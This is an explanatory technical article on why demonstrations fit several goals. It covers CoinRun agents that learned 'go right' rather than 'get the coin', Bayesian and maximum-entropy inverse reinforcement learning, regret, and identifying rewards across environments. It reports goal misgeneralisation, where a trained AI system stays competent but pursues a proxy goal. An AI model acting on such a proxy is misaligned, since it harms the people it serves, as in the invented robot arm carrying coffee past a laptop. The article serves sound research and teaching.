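# Telling apart goals that fit the same demonstrations

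## Why the same demonstrations fit several goals

In learning from demonstrations, a person performs a task and an AI system is trained to infer from the examples what to do in situations the person never showed. This suits tasks that people find easier to do than to describe, such as driving. A long-standing difficulty is that a set of demonstrations usually fits more than one goal. A candidate goal is any goal that would account for the demonstrations so far, and the intended goal is the one the person actually has. A system that settles on the wrong candidate can still reproduce every example perfectly, so the error may go unnoticed until the system meets a situation where the two goals call for different behaviour.

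The video game CoinRun shows the difficulty plainly, although its learner gets points instead of demonstrations. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the game to test how well programs handle levels they have never seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to collect a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents (the programs that control the character) on levels where the coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

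*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines the two goals as rewards. R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels these happen at the same moment, so any behaviour that is best for R is also best for R′. "Go right" is therefore a proxy goal, meaning that it calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there.

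A player who wants the coin and a player who wants whatever is at the right-hand end of the level have different goals, even though both reach for the same object when the coin is at that end. If the coin is moved, the first player turns back for it, while the second keeps running to the right.

In CoinRun, collecting more data of the same kind does not help an agent distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". One of the agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained met roughly 2 million different levels. These varied widely in difficulty and could teach an agent a great deal about obstacles, but every one had its coin at the far right, so none gave evidence against "go right". Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If every behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal on a level is also optimal for the true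 goal, training on that level never produces a signal against the proxy. Levels with the coin elsewhere do help, and even a small share of them improved the agents of Langosco and colleagues a good deal.

When several goals fit the same demonstrations, Langosco and colleagues think the one a learner acquires depends mostly on inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a model and its training method towards some patterns over others. They expect learners to pick up proxy goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, though the training rewards did not favour colour over shape.

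CoinRun had a third candidate goal, "go to the wall". To distinguish it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So one training run had produced two different proxies in the same system, and no one could have detected either from the score on the training levels.

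### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) defines the standard terms needed to state the problem for demonstrations. A reward function specifies a goal exactly by giving a number to each action in each situation. A policy specifies which action to take in every situation. A path is a sequence of situations and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting for less. In reinforcement learning, the learner uses rewards to find a policy, by trying things out and keeping what brings a high return.

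Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour, typically a set of demonstrated paths, and looks for the reward function that best explains it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set can contain several reward functions, which is why a current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still describes IRL as inherently ill-posed.

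Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If one reward function is double another, the same choices are optimal under both in every situation. Trivially, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Langosco and colleagues, borrowing from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, distinguish between ambiguity due to rescaling and the kind that causes trouble, where the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions whose optimal behaviour differs somewhere else. A distinguishing situation is one where two candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation can arise when the learner meets its first distinguishing situation after training.

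*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends the same idea beyond demonstrations. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if they have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations in training. The paper proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. An agent can also learn the intended goal by luck.

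Variation across demonstrations is also ambiguous. Suppose a person carries a cup close to the table in some examples and high above it in others. Height may not matter to them, or it may matter and they were attending to something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that behaviour alone cannot separate these explanations, and that existing methods implicitly assume the first, treating whatever varies across demonstrations as unimportant.

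### Weighing the candidates

If several reward functions fit, a learner can keep them all and assign each a probability, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their opening example has four states and a demonstrator whose actions keep leading back to one of them, s1. From s1, the demonstrator's action leads at random to s1, s2 or s3. The demonstrator may value s1, but the same behaviour makes sense if the reward is in s2 or s3 and s1 is only the way to reach it. A learner that kept just one of these three explanations would lose the information that the other two are also reasonable.

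The tool for the job is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | demonstration) = P(demonstration | goal) × P(goal) / P(demonstration)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of a candidate goal before the demonstration. P(demonstration | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of this demonstration if the person had that goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the candidate after the demonstration. The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidates, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1. If two goals make a demonstration equally probable, seeing it doesn't change their odds relative to each other.

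To compute a likelihood the learner needs some account of how people act on their goals. Perfect optimality is too strict, because one clumsy movement would then rule out the true goal for good. The usual choice is a noisily rational demonstrator, who mostly picks good paths and sometimes picks worse ones:

P(path | R) = exp(R(path)) / Z(R)

Here R(path) is the total reward along the path under the candidate reward function R. The exponential turns that total into a positive weight, which grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each extra unit of reward. Z(R) is the sum of the weights of all the paths the person could have taken, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. Adding the same constant to every path's reward doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels. Multiplying all the rewards by a number greater than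 1 makes the demonstrator more reliable, and with a large enough multiplier the demonstrator almost never strays from the best path.

The formula comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). They derived it as the distribution over paths that matches the features of the demonstrated behaviour, such as miles on each type of road, and assumes nothing else. They tested it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, against 72.4% for the fastest route. That is respectable, but the best rival IRL model reached 77.7%, so the result is only weak evidence for this exact formula. The formula is also exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. When chance plays a part, Ziebart and colleagues use an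 approximation.

Ramachandran and Amir use a related model that scores single actions instead of whole paths, with a parameter for how far to trust the demonstrator's competence. The two models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. If two of three equally good routes begin with the same road, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives half to the route that starts on its own road and a quarter to each of the others. A learner could then mistake an effect of where the roads fork for a driver's preference.

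### The mug, the laptop and the person

An invented example illustrates the arithmetic here and the methods in later sections. Someone guides a robot arm that carries a mug along a table, with a wall on one side and a laptop and a person side by side on the other. The arm could take three routes: along the wall, down the middle, or close past the laptop and the person. In the demonstration, it goes along the wall.

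Because the laptop and the person are side by side, moving away from one means moving away from the other, and towards the wall. Four candidate goals therefore rank the three routes identically. If the routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 under each goal, their weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The route along the wall then has probability 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67 under all four goals.

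| Candidate goal | Prior | Probability of the demonstrated path | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: avoid the laptop | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1/4 |
| P: avoid the person | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1/4 |
| B: avoid both | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1/4 |
| N: follow the wall | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1/4 |

The demonstration is evidence against some goals. If the list had included "keep close to the laptop", with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the demonstrated path would have had a probability of only 0.09 under that goal. One demonstration would have cut its odds against any of the four by a factor of about 7.4, and five by a factor of about 22,000. A reward of zero everywhere makes all three routes equally likely, so each demonstration roughly halves its odds too. But the likelihood ratio between any two of L, P, B and N stays at 1, however many demonstrations there are.

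This kind of uncertainty can be measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer removes one bit when it rules out half of a set of equally likely candidates, so four equally likely goals amount to 2 bits. The demonstration leaves the learner's uncertainty unchanged at 2 bits.

Suppose the intended goal is L but the learner has learned N, and after training the laptop is placed against the wall. The arm will follow the wall and carry the coffee right past the keyboard, moving as smoothly as it did in training.

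Real tasks are more ambiguous than this example, which simplifies one from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, a robot arm delivers a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a human, and a single demonstration could mean staying close to the human, avoiding the laptop, both, or just moving in curves. The simulated people may like, dislike or ignore each of five features of a path, which makes 242 possible preferences. If all were equally likely at the start, identifying one would take nearly 8 bits of information. Even L is ambiguous. *GIFT* (2026) notes that a robot may interpret demonstrations of keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop as "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. Those two goals are indistinguishable until another water-sensitive object is on the table.

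A learner that has to act immediately can hedge across the candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average of those functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This is a sensible way to act under 2 bits of uncertainty, but it doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Getting below 2 bits takes another kind of evidence. New situations can supply it. If the laptop is moved to the far end of the table, for example, a demonstration there will favour some candidates over others. A teacher who knows what the learner is missing can choose such a situation on purpose. Classical IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching, because it assumes a human who acts optimally in isolation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Russell and his co-authors, instead treats human and robot as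 partners in a game whose optimal solutions include active teaching. The learner can also ask the person about features that the demonstrations left open. A developer can train several models, each embodying a different reading of the data, and have someone choose among them, as Armstrong and colleagues did in CoinRun with one bit of human feedback. A designer's handwritten reward function is also evidence, if the learner reads it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

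## Listing the candidate goals and finding which differences matter

The four goals in the mug example came from a list written by hand. A learner can instead work with the whole set of reward functions that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised, which researchers now call the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a version of this set for people whose behaviour falls short of the best by an amount within known limits.

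The test for membership compares the demonstrated action in each situation with every alternative. Q(s, a) stands for the return a person can expect if they take action a in situation s and then carry on as demonstrated. In the notation of Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, a reward function belongs to the set if

Q(s, demonstrated action) − Q(s, a) ≥ 0

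for every situation s and every other action a. If the reward depends only on the current situation, the immediate reward is the same whichever action the person takes, so it drops out of the comparison. The lecture slides by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through this step. The demonstrated action then only has to lead to situations that are at least as valuable, on average, as those the alternatives lead to.

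Many learners also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop. The return of a policy is then w · Φ, where w is the list of weights and Φ is the total amount of each feature that the policy is expected to collect. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, write the feasible set as all the weights for which

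w · (Φ of the demonstrated policy − Φ of another policy) ≥ 0

for every other policy. Each inequality draws a flat boundary through the space of possible weights and keeps everything on one side of it, which is a half-space. The feasible set is where all the half-spaces overlap.

The mug example has a simple feasible set. Suppose the arm pays a penalty of l per unit of closeness to the laptop, p per unit of closeness to the person and n per unit of distance from the wall. All three quantities are 0 on the route along the wall, 1 down the middle and 2 on the far side. Both rival routes then give the same condition, l + p + n ≥ 0. Goals L, P, B and N all satisfy it, but so do some goals missing from the list. With l = −3 and p = 4, for example, the person likes having the mug near the laptop, but their dislike of having it near people is slightly stronger.

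A recipe based on a result in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also generates the whole set of candidate goals. It starts with any choice of value for each situation. Each demonstrated action then gets a reward equal to the value of the current situation minus the expected value of the next one. Every other action gets a reward calculated the same way, minus any penalty of zero or more. Noise in the demonstrations can determine the penalties, because bad mistakes are rarer than mild ones, but it leaves the values undetermined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues count one free number per situation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), even for a learner that knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action. If the arm's situation is just its position on a table of 100 squares, 100 numbers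 are undetermined.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Most of the differences between goals that fit the demonstrations may not matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. For example, a learner that only has to find the best behaviour can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

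Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless in this sense, and so is potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and one square near the window has a potential of 5, while all the others have 0, moving onto that square adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Moving off it one step later subtracts 5, which is worth 4.5 after a step of discounting, so the visit adds nothing overall. Along a whole path, everything cancels except the potential of the starting square, which the arm's actions can't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change which is best.

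They also compare what different demonstrators reveal. If the demonstrator is noisily rational and the learner knows the noise level, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. A perfect demonstrator leaves far more ambiguity, because the learner sees which actions are best but not how bad the others are. That matters if the learner can't find the best policy and has to settle for another. Brown and colleagues show that a reward function can make the expert's policy optimal and still give the same score to two other policies, one of which is far worse under the true reward.

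S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose there is a ridge across the table, and crossing it spills coffee one time in ten. One reward function subtracts 10 for each spill, and another subtracts 1 for each crossing, whether or not anything spills. Both subtract 1 per crossing on average, so no demonstration on this table can separate them. On a new table where crossing spills coffee half the time, the first subtracts 5 per crossing on average, while the second still subtracts 1. If the penalty for going round is 3, the intended goal may favor going round while the arm crosses because it learned the other reward function.

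Shaping can also cause trouble if the discount factor changes. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor was 0.9 but the robot plans with 0.5. Moving onto the window square still earns 4.5, but the penalty for moving off it is now only 2.5 after discounting. A pointless visit therefore earns a net reward of 2, and the arm will make a detour to collect it.

Even a small change in the discount factor or the environment can matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate had presumed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the environment would give similar optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is not guaranteed, using a measure of distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. If the environment works differently in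 even one situation, rewards that fit the demonstrations can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. The window square shows why a small change in the discount factor can matter. If the potential is 500 instead of 5, a change from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to make the pointless visit earn 5.

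These are worst cases, and a real learner has no particular reason to pick a reward function with a huge potential on one square. The result about changed environments also depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the learner knows that the true reward has a restricted form, this can remove some of the ambiguity. Still, a developer can't get assurance about a new environment from demonstrations in the old one alone. Demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can supply much of the missing information, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give conditions under which such demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant.

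### Measuring ambiguity by regret

One way to measure the remaining ambiguity is by the volume of the feasible set of weights, as Brown and colleagues do. They calculate that each random half-space cuts the volume in half, so seven are enough to remove 99% of it. Measuring ambiguity this way is close to counting bits. In practice the half-spaces aren't random, and repeated demonstrations with the laptop and the person side by side give the same one every time. Volume also doesn't measure how much the remaining candidate goals differ in the actions they lead to.

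Regret measures that disagreement as how much worse a behaviour does, by the intended goal, than the best behaviour available. Suppose after training the laptop stands against the wall at one end of the table and the person sits by the wall at the other. An arm that follows the wall now passes close to both. It can go round either of them, with a penalty of 1 for each detour. Passing near the laptop has a penalty of 10 if the laptop matters, and passing near the person has a penalty of 20 if the person matters. Under N neither matters, but each detour still has a penalty of 1 because it leaves the wall.

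| Behaviour | Regret under L | Under P | Under B | Under N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoid only the laptop | 0 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Avoid only the person | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Ignore both | 9 | 19 | 28 | 0 | 14 |

Under B, for example, ignoring both gives a penalty of 10 + 20 = 30 and the best behaviour a penalty of 2 for detours, so the regret is 28.

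The learner still has 2 bits of uncertainty, as it did on the training table. The uncertainty did no harm there because the route along the wall was best under all four goals. Here it could lead to a regret as high as 28 or as low as 1 or 2, depending on what the arm does. Avoiding both is the best behaviour under only one of the four goals, but its regret never exceeds 2.

The number of bits a question removes is also a poor guide to which question to ask. "Does the laptop matter?" splits the four goals evenly and so removes one bit. If the answer is yes, L and B remain, and the arm should avoid both. If it is no, P and N remain, and the arm should avoid only the person. In either case, its average regret falls from 1 to 0.5. "Does exactly one of the two matter?" also removes one bit, but the arm should still avoid both whatever the answer, so its average regret stays at 1.

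A learner with less uncertainty can even have a higher expected regret. Suppose other evidence has made it 96% sure of N, with the remaining 4% on B, which is only 0.24 bits of uncertainty. Its best behaviour is now to ignore both, with an expected regret of 0.04 × 28 = 1.12, compared with 1 when it had 2 bits. If B turns out to be right, the regret is 28.

Calculating regret requires knowing which situations the system will meet and how bad its mistakes there would be. It also requires a common scale for the candidate goals. If someone multiplied all the rewards under N by 100, the best behaviour under N would stay the same, but avoiding both would have a regret of 200 under that goal and an average of 50.5. Ignoring both would still average 14 and would become the better hedge. So a change of scale that is harmless for a single goal can matter when a learner averages over several. *Inverse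 Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) handles this by restricting rewards to non-negative numbers that sum to 1. This puts every candidate on one scale, but it doesn't establish whether a spilled coffee is ten times as bad as a detour. Potential shaping needs no such correction, since it shifts the value of all policies equally. A learner that doesn't know which column of the table is the true one can at best put a bound on its regret.

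### When the intended goal is missing

The table has columns only for the listed goals, so if the intended goal isn't listed, the table leaves out the regret that matters. Suppose the person also wants the mug kept away from some papers, and the learner has no feature for papers. "Avoid both" may then take the mug over them, and the calculated average of 1 wouldn't reflect that. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the missing goal, because the posteriors of the listed goals always add up to 1. The learner divides all its confidence among wrong goals, and more demonstrations may concentrate it on one of them.

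One warning sign is that no candidate explains the behaviour well. To look for it, a learner can estimate how reliable the demonstrator is along with the goal, by putting a multiplier β into the noisily rational model:

P(path | R, β) = exp(β × R(path)) / Z(R, β)

Z has the same role as before, and a β of 0 means that the person's choices look random. Suppose the demonstrator consistently steers round a wet patch that moves from day to day, and that in nine demonstrations the arm takes each of the three routes three times. Under L, P, B and N the routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so the demonstrations earn an average of 1, the same as random choices would. The best estimate of β is therefore 0 under all four goals, even though the person's choices aren't random. If the learner had fixed β at 1 instead, the nine demonstrations would be about 16 times more likely under a reward of zero everywhere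 than under any of the four goals. Either result is a good reason to stop and find out what is missing.

Low confidence reveals a missing goal only if that goal has already led to different behaviour, so this check misses the case that matters most for goal misgeneralisation. If the wet patch had always been on the laptop's side of the table, the arm might have followed the wall every time, and the learner's confidence in the listed goals would have risen with each demonstration.

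It can also be a false alarm, because a clumsy demonstrator looks much like a careful one with an unlisted goal. A longer list doesn't solve this. Rolland and colleagues restate a theorem of Cao and colleagues which implies that, if rewards can take any form, some reward function exactly explains any behaviour in which each action has some chance of occurring. A learner with that much freedom would conclude that the person thinks all three routes are equally good. The check works only if the list is short enough that some behaviour would fit none of the goals on it.

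Yao and colleagues find two similar outcomes when a learner assumes the wrong discount factor. Either no reward function reproduces the experts' behaviour, which exposes the mistake, or one does but may still be wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so a wrong discount factor was easier to notice with more experts.

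Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a set of candidate rewards that the learner thinks are likely. If the set contains the true reward with probability 1 − δ, any guarantee that holds for every reward in the set holds for the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 0.05, the guarantee could fail up to one time in twenty. This is useful to a developer who can estimate δ, but demonstrations that look the same under listed and unlisted goals can't provide that estimate.

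The assumed link between goals and behaviour can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in it a learner can tolerate and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator can tolerate none. A learner that uses the noisily rational model that scores single actions can tolerate any error as long as the demonstrator takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. Real people don't always meet even that condition. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced them.

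### Why behaviour can't fix both the goal and the person's rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that, without further assumptions, we can't learn how rational a person is from the same demonstrations we use to infer their goal. In the formula above, the probability of a path depends only on the product β × R(path), so a β of 1 with reward R predicts exactly the same behaviour as a β of −1 with reward −R. In the mug example, a person who wants to protect the laptop and chooses sensibly behaves just like a person who wants coffee on the laptop and reliably makes the worst choice. A person with no preferences at all, who follows the wall out of habit, would also produce the same demonstrations.

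Simplicity is not a reliable way to pick out the sensible explanation. The reversed explanation needs only two more minus signs, and "follows the wall out of habit" is simpler than either. As Skalse and Abate report the theorems, a learner that looks for the simplest combination of goal and rationality will always have degenerate solutions available. More data of the same kind can't remove them. A robot that adopted the reversed explanation and then planned competently would steer the coffee towards the keyboard.

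This result is stronger than the ambiguity among L, P, B and N, because moving the laptop would separate those four goals but not a goal from its mirror image. Behaviour alone cannot identify the goal, and every method for narrowing down the candidates assumes something about the person.

| Evidence the learner uses | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in several environments | They pursue the same reward in each, with errors of a known kind |
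| Rare situations added to training | The feedback they give there reflects the intended goal |
| Demonstrations chosen to teach | They know roughly what the learner is missing and choose examples to supply it |
| Words added to demonstrations | The words are true of the intended goal |
| Answers about cases where candidates disagree | They usually pick the option that the intended goal ranks higher |
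| Answers to a language model's questions | They have one task in mind and can describe it |
| A choice among trained hypotheses | They recognise the right behaviour when they see it |
| A written reward function | It leads to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind |

Tests for leftover ambiguity before deployment inherit the assumption behind whatever evidence they use.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each settles something the other leaves open. But they also find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same, so they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

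## Demonstrating in several environments

Changing the environment helps because goals that lead to the same behaviour on one table can lead to different behaviour on another. Suppose the demonstrator from the mug example uses the table from the regret example, where the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of the wall. Each of the four goals has a different best behaviour there. For example, the best behaviour under L is to go round only the laptop, while under N it is to follow the wall.

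One demonstration is enough if the demonstrator is reliable. With a β of 5, each extra unit of regret makes a behaviour about 150 times less likely. Going round only the laptop has a probability of 0.993 under L, 0.007 under N and practically zero under P and B. With equal priors, the posterior of L is therefore 99.3%, and the learner's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 0.06. With a β of 1, the posterior of L is only 79%, and N has nearly all the rest, because a careless demonstrator could easily make one pointless detour. A second matching demonstration raises the posterior of L to 93%.

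Each new environment constrains the feasible set with its own half-spaces. If a detour has a penalty of d, going round only the laptop implies a penalty of at least d for passing near the laptop and at most d for passing near the person. This rules out the unlisted goal of wanting the mug near the laptop. Moving the laptop and the person but keeping them side by side would have left L and P tied.

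These inequalities show which penalties are larger than d, but not how large they are. A learner that could lengthen or shorten the detour could find out.

### Letting the learner choose

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh ask how much a learner could find out if it chose the environments itself. In their setting, the reward depends only on the situation the demonstrator arrives in. Two reward functions then lead to the same behaviour in every environment only if one is a rescaled version of the other, with or without a constant added. They therefore rescale every reward function to run from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best, so that rewards of 2, 5 and 8 become 0, 0.5 and 1. They also assume that the demonstrator isn't indifferent to everything.

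They prove that a learner with complete control over where each action leads can recover the rescaled reward to any accuracy. Suppose there are 100 squares. The learner pairs them off and, on each square, lets the demonstrator either stay forever or move to the paired square. One demonstration of what to do on every square settles 50 comparisons. The learner can identify the best square after seven such demonstrations, and the worst after another seven.

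On each remaining square, the learner then asks the demonstrator to choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The gamble is worth 1 − α, so the square's reward is at least 1 − α if the demonstrator stays and at most 1 − α otherwise. The learner starts with α at 0.5 and adjusts it separately for each square, halving the range of possible rewards with each answer. After seven rounds, or 21 demonstrations in total, every range is narrower than 0.01.

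Doubling the number of squares would add only two demonstrations, and halving the permitted error would add one. In general, the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is now the number of situations and ε is the permitted error. The number is so small because each demonstration settles a yes-or-no question about every square at once.

But a mug on a real table can't jump from any square to any other, and the demonstrator must never make a mistake, because one wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study a learner that has to choose from a restricted set of environments. Their greedy method works out the least informative result each environment could give, then picks the environment where that result removes the most volume from the feasible set. They prove that this method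 needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to come close to what the best possible strategy can guarantee.

They tested it on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the learner places the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the largest error on any square was more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. So most of the improvement came from variety alone, although the greedy method needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97.

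### Tasks that arrive one by one

A system in use usually can't choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward in each task into a known part R, specific to the task, and an unknown part θ, which belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers things like not boxing in neighbouring cars.

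The learner proposes a policy for each task. If it falls short of the best policy by more than a tolerance ε, that counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best behaviour. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible, and acts as if its centre, c, were the true one. When it makes a mistake, the demonstrated policy beats the proposed one by more than ε under θ + R, but doesn't beat it under c + R. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels R:

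(θ − c) · (Φ of the demonstrated policy − Φ of the proposed policy) > ε

A flat cut through the centre therefore has θ on a known side. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest possible ellipsoid around what remains. With three unknown weights, each mistake removes at least 12% of the volume. The cuts never remove candidates very close to θ, so the volume can't shrink forever. With d now standing for the number of unknown weights, this limits the number of mistakes to

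2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

With three weights for the laptop, the person and the wall, each between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner can make at most 101 mistakes. With 100 weights, the limit is about 121,000. Amin and colleagues prove that when the tasks are as unhelpful as possible, any algorithm's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerance. If the learner chooses the tasks instead, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many situations there are.

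These guarantees assume that the person demonstrates a whole policy. If they show single paths instead, Amin and colleagues have them start from the situation where the learner went wrong, because a path from a fresh start might never reach that situation. The learner must also combine several mistakes before each cut, so the limit on mistakes is higher.

A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when they happen. If every task takes place on the original mug table, the learner can copy the first demonstration, make no further mistakes and learn nothing more about L and P. Its next mistake may come when someone moves the laptop, and the method needs a person to check every task until then.

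Changing only the task reward on the original table, for example by rewarding speed, wouldn't help either. Every route there is as close to the laptop as to the person, so raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount leaves each route's total unchanged. Amin and colleagues show that no choice of task rewards can reveal this kind of difference in a fixed environment.

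### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two environments can be enough if the demonstrator is noisily rational. In one environment, every reward function that fits has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here π(a | s) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in situation s, and λ is their noise level. The learner knows both. A single environment leaves the values v(s), one number per situation, undetermined.

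A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own π and v. Setting the two equal gives one equation for each situation and action, with two unknown values per situation. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if

w₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected w₁ of the next situation) = w₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected w₂ of the next situation)

holds for every situation and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each expectation uses the transition probabilities of its own environment. If the pair passes, the learner can recover the reward up to an added constant.

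Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. The learner stacks the blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for all the actions into one matrix. It can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has a rank, or number of independent rows, of 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of situations.

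Suppose a table has two squares, A and B, and the arm can stay or cross. Two demonstrators pursue the same reward on this table, but one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. A difference in patience counts as a difference in environment here, and the matrix is

| Action | Patient, A | Patient, B | Impatient, A | Impatient, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay on B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
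| Cross from A | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cross from B | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same sum as the first two, so only three rows are independent. The required rank is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so this case meets the condition. The patient demonstrator gives more weight to where a move leads, so comparing the two demonstrators lets the learner separate a move's immediate reward from its later consequences.

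This method fails for a radio that switches itself on and off regardless of what the arm does. In one room, the radio has a 90% chance of staying as it is at each step, and in the other it is equally likely to be on or off. With a discount factor of 0.9 in both rooms, the two rows for staying are (0.19, −0.09, 0.55, −0.45) and (−0.09, 0.19, −0.45, 0.55). The rows for crossing are the same as those for staying, so the rank is only 2. If people can't influence the radio, we can't tell from their choices whether they like having it on. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can resolve this ambiguity, which matters only if the robot is given access to the switch.

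A pair of environments can also pass the test too narrowly to be useful. If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, Rolland and colleagues give a margin of error within which a pass is certain to be genuine. For the two-square table, this margin is about 0.18 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but only about 0.004 with 0.9 and 0.89.

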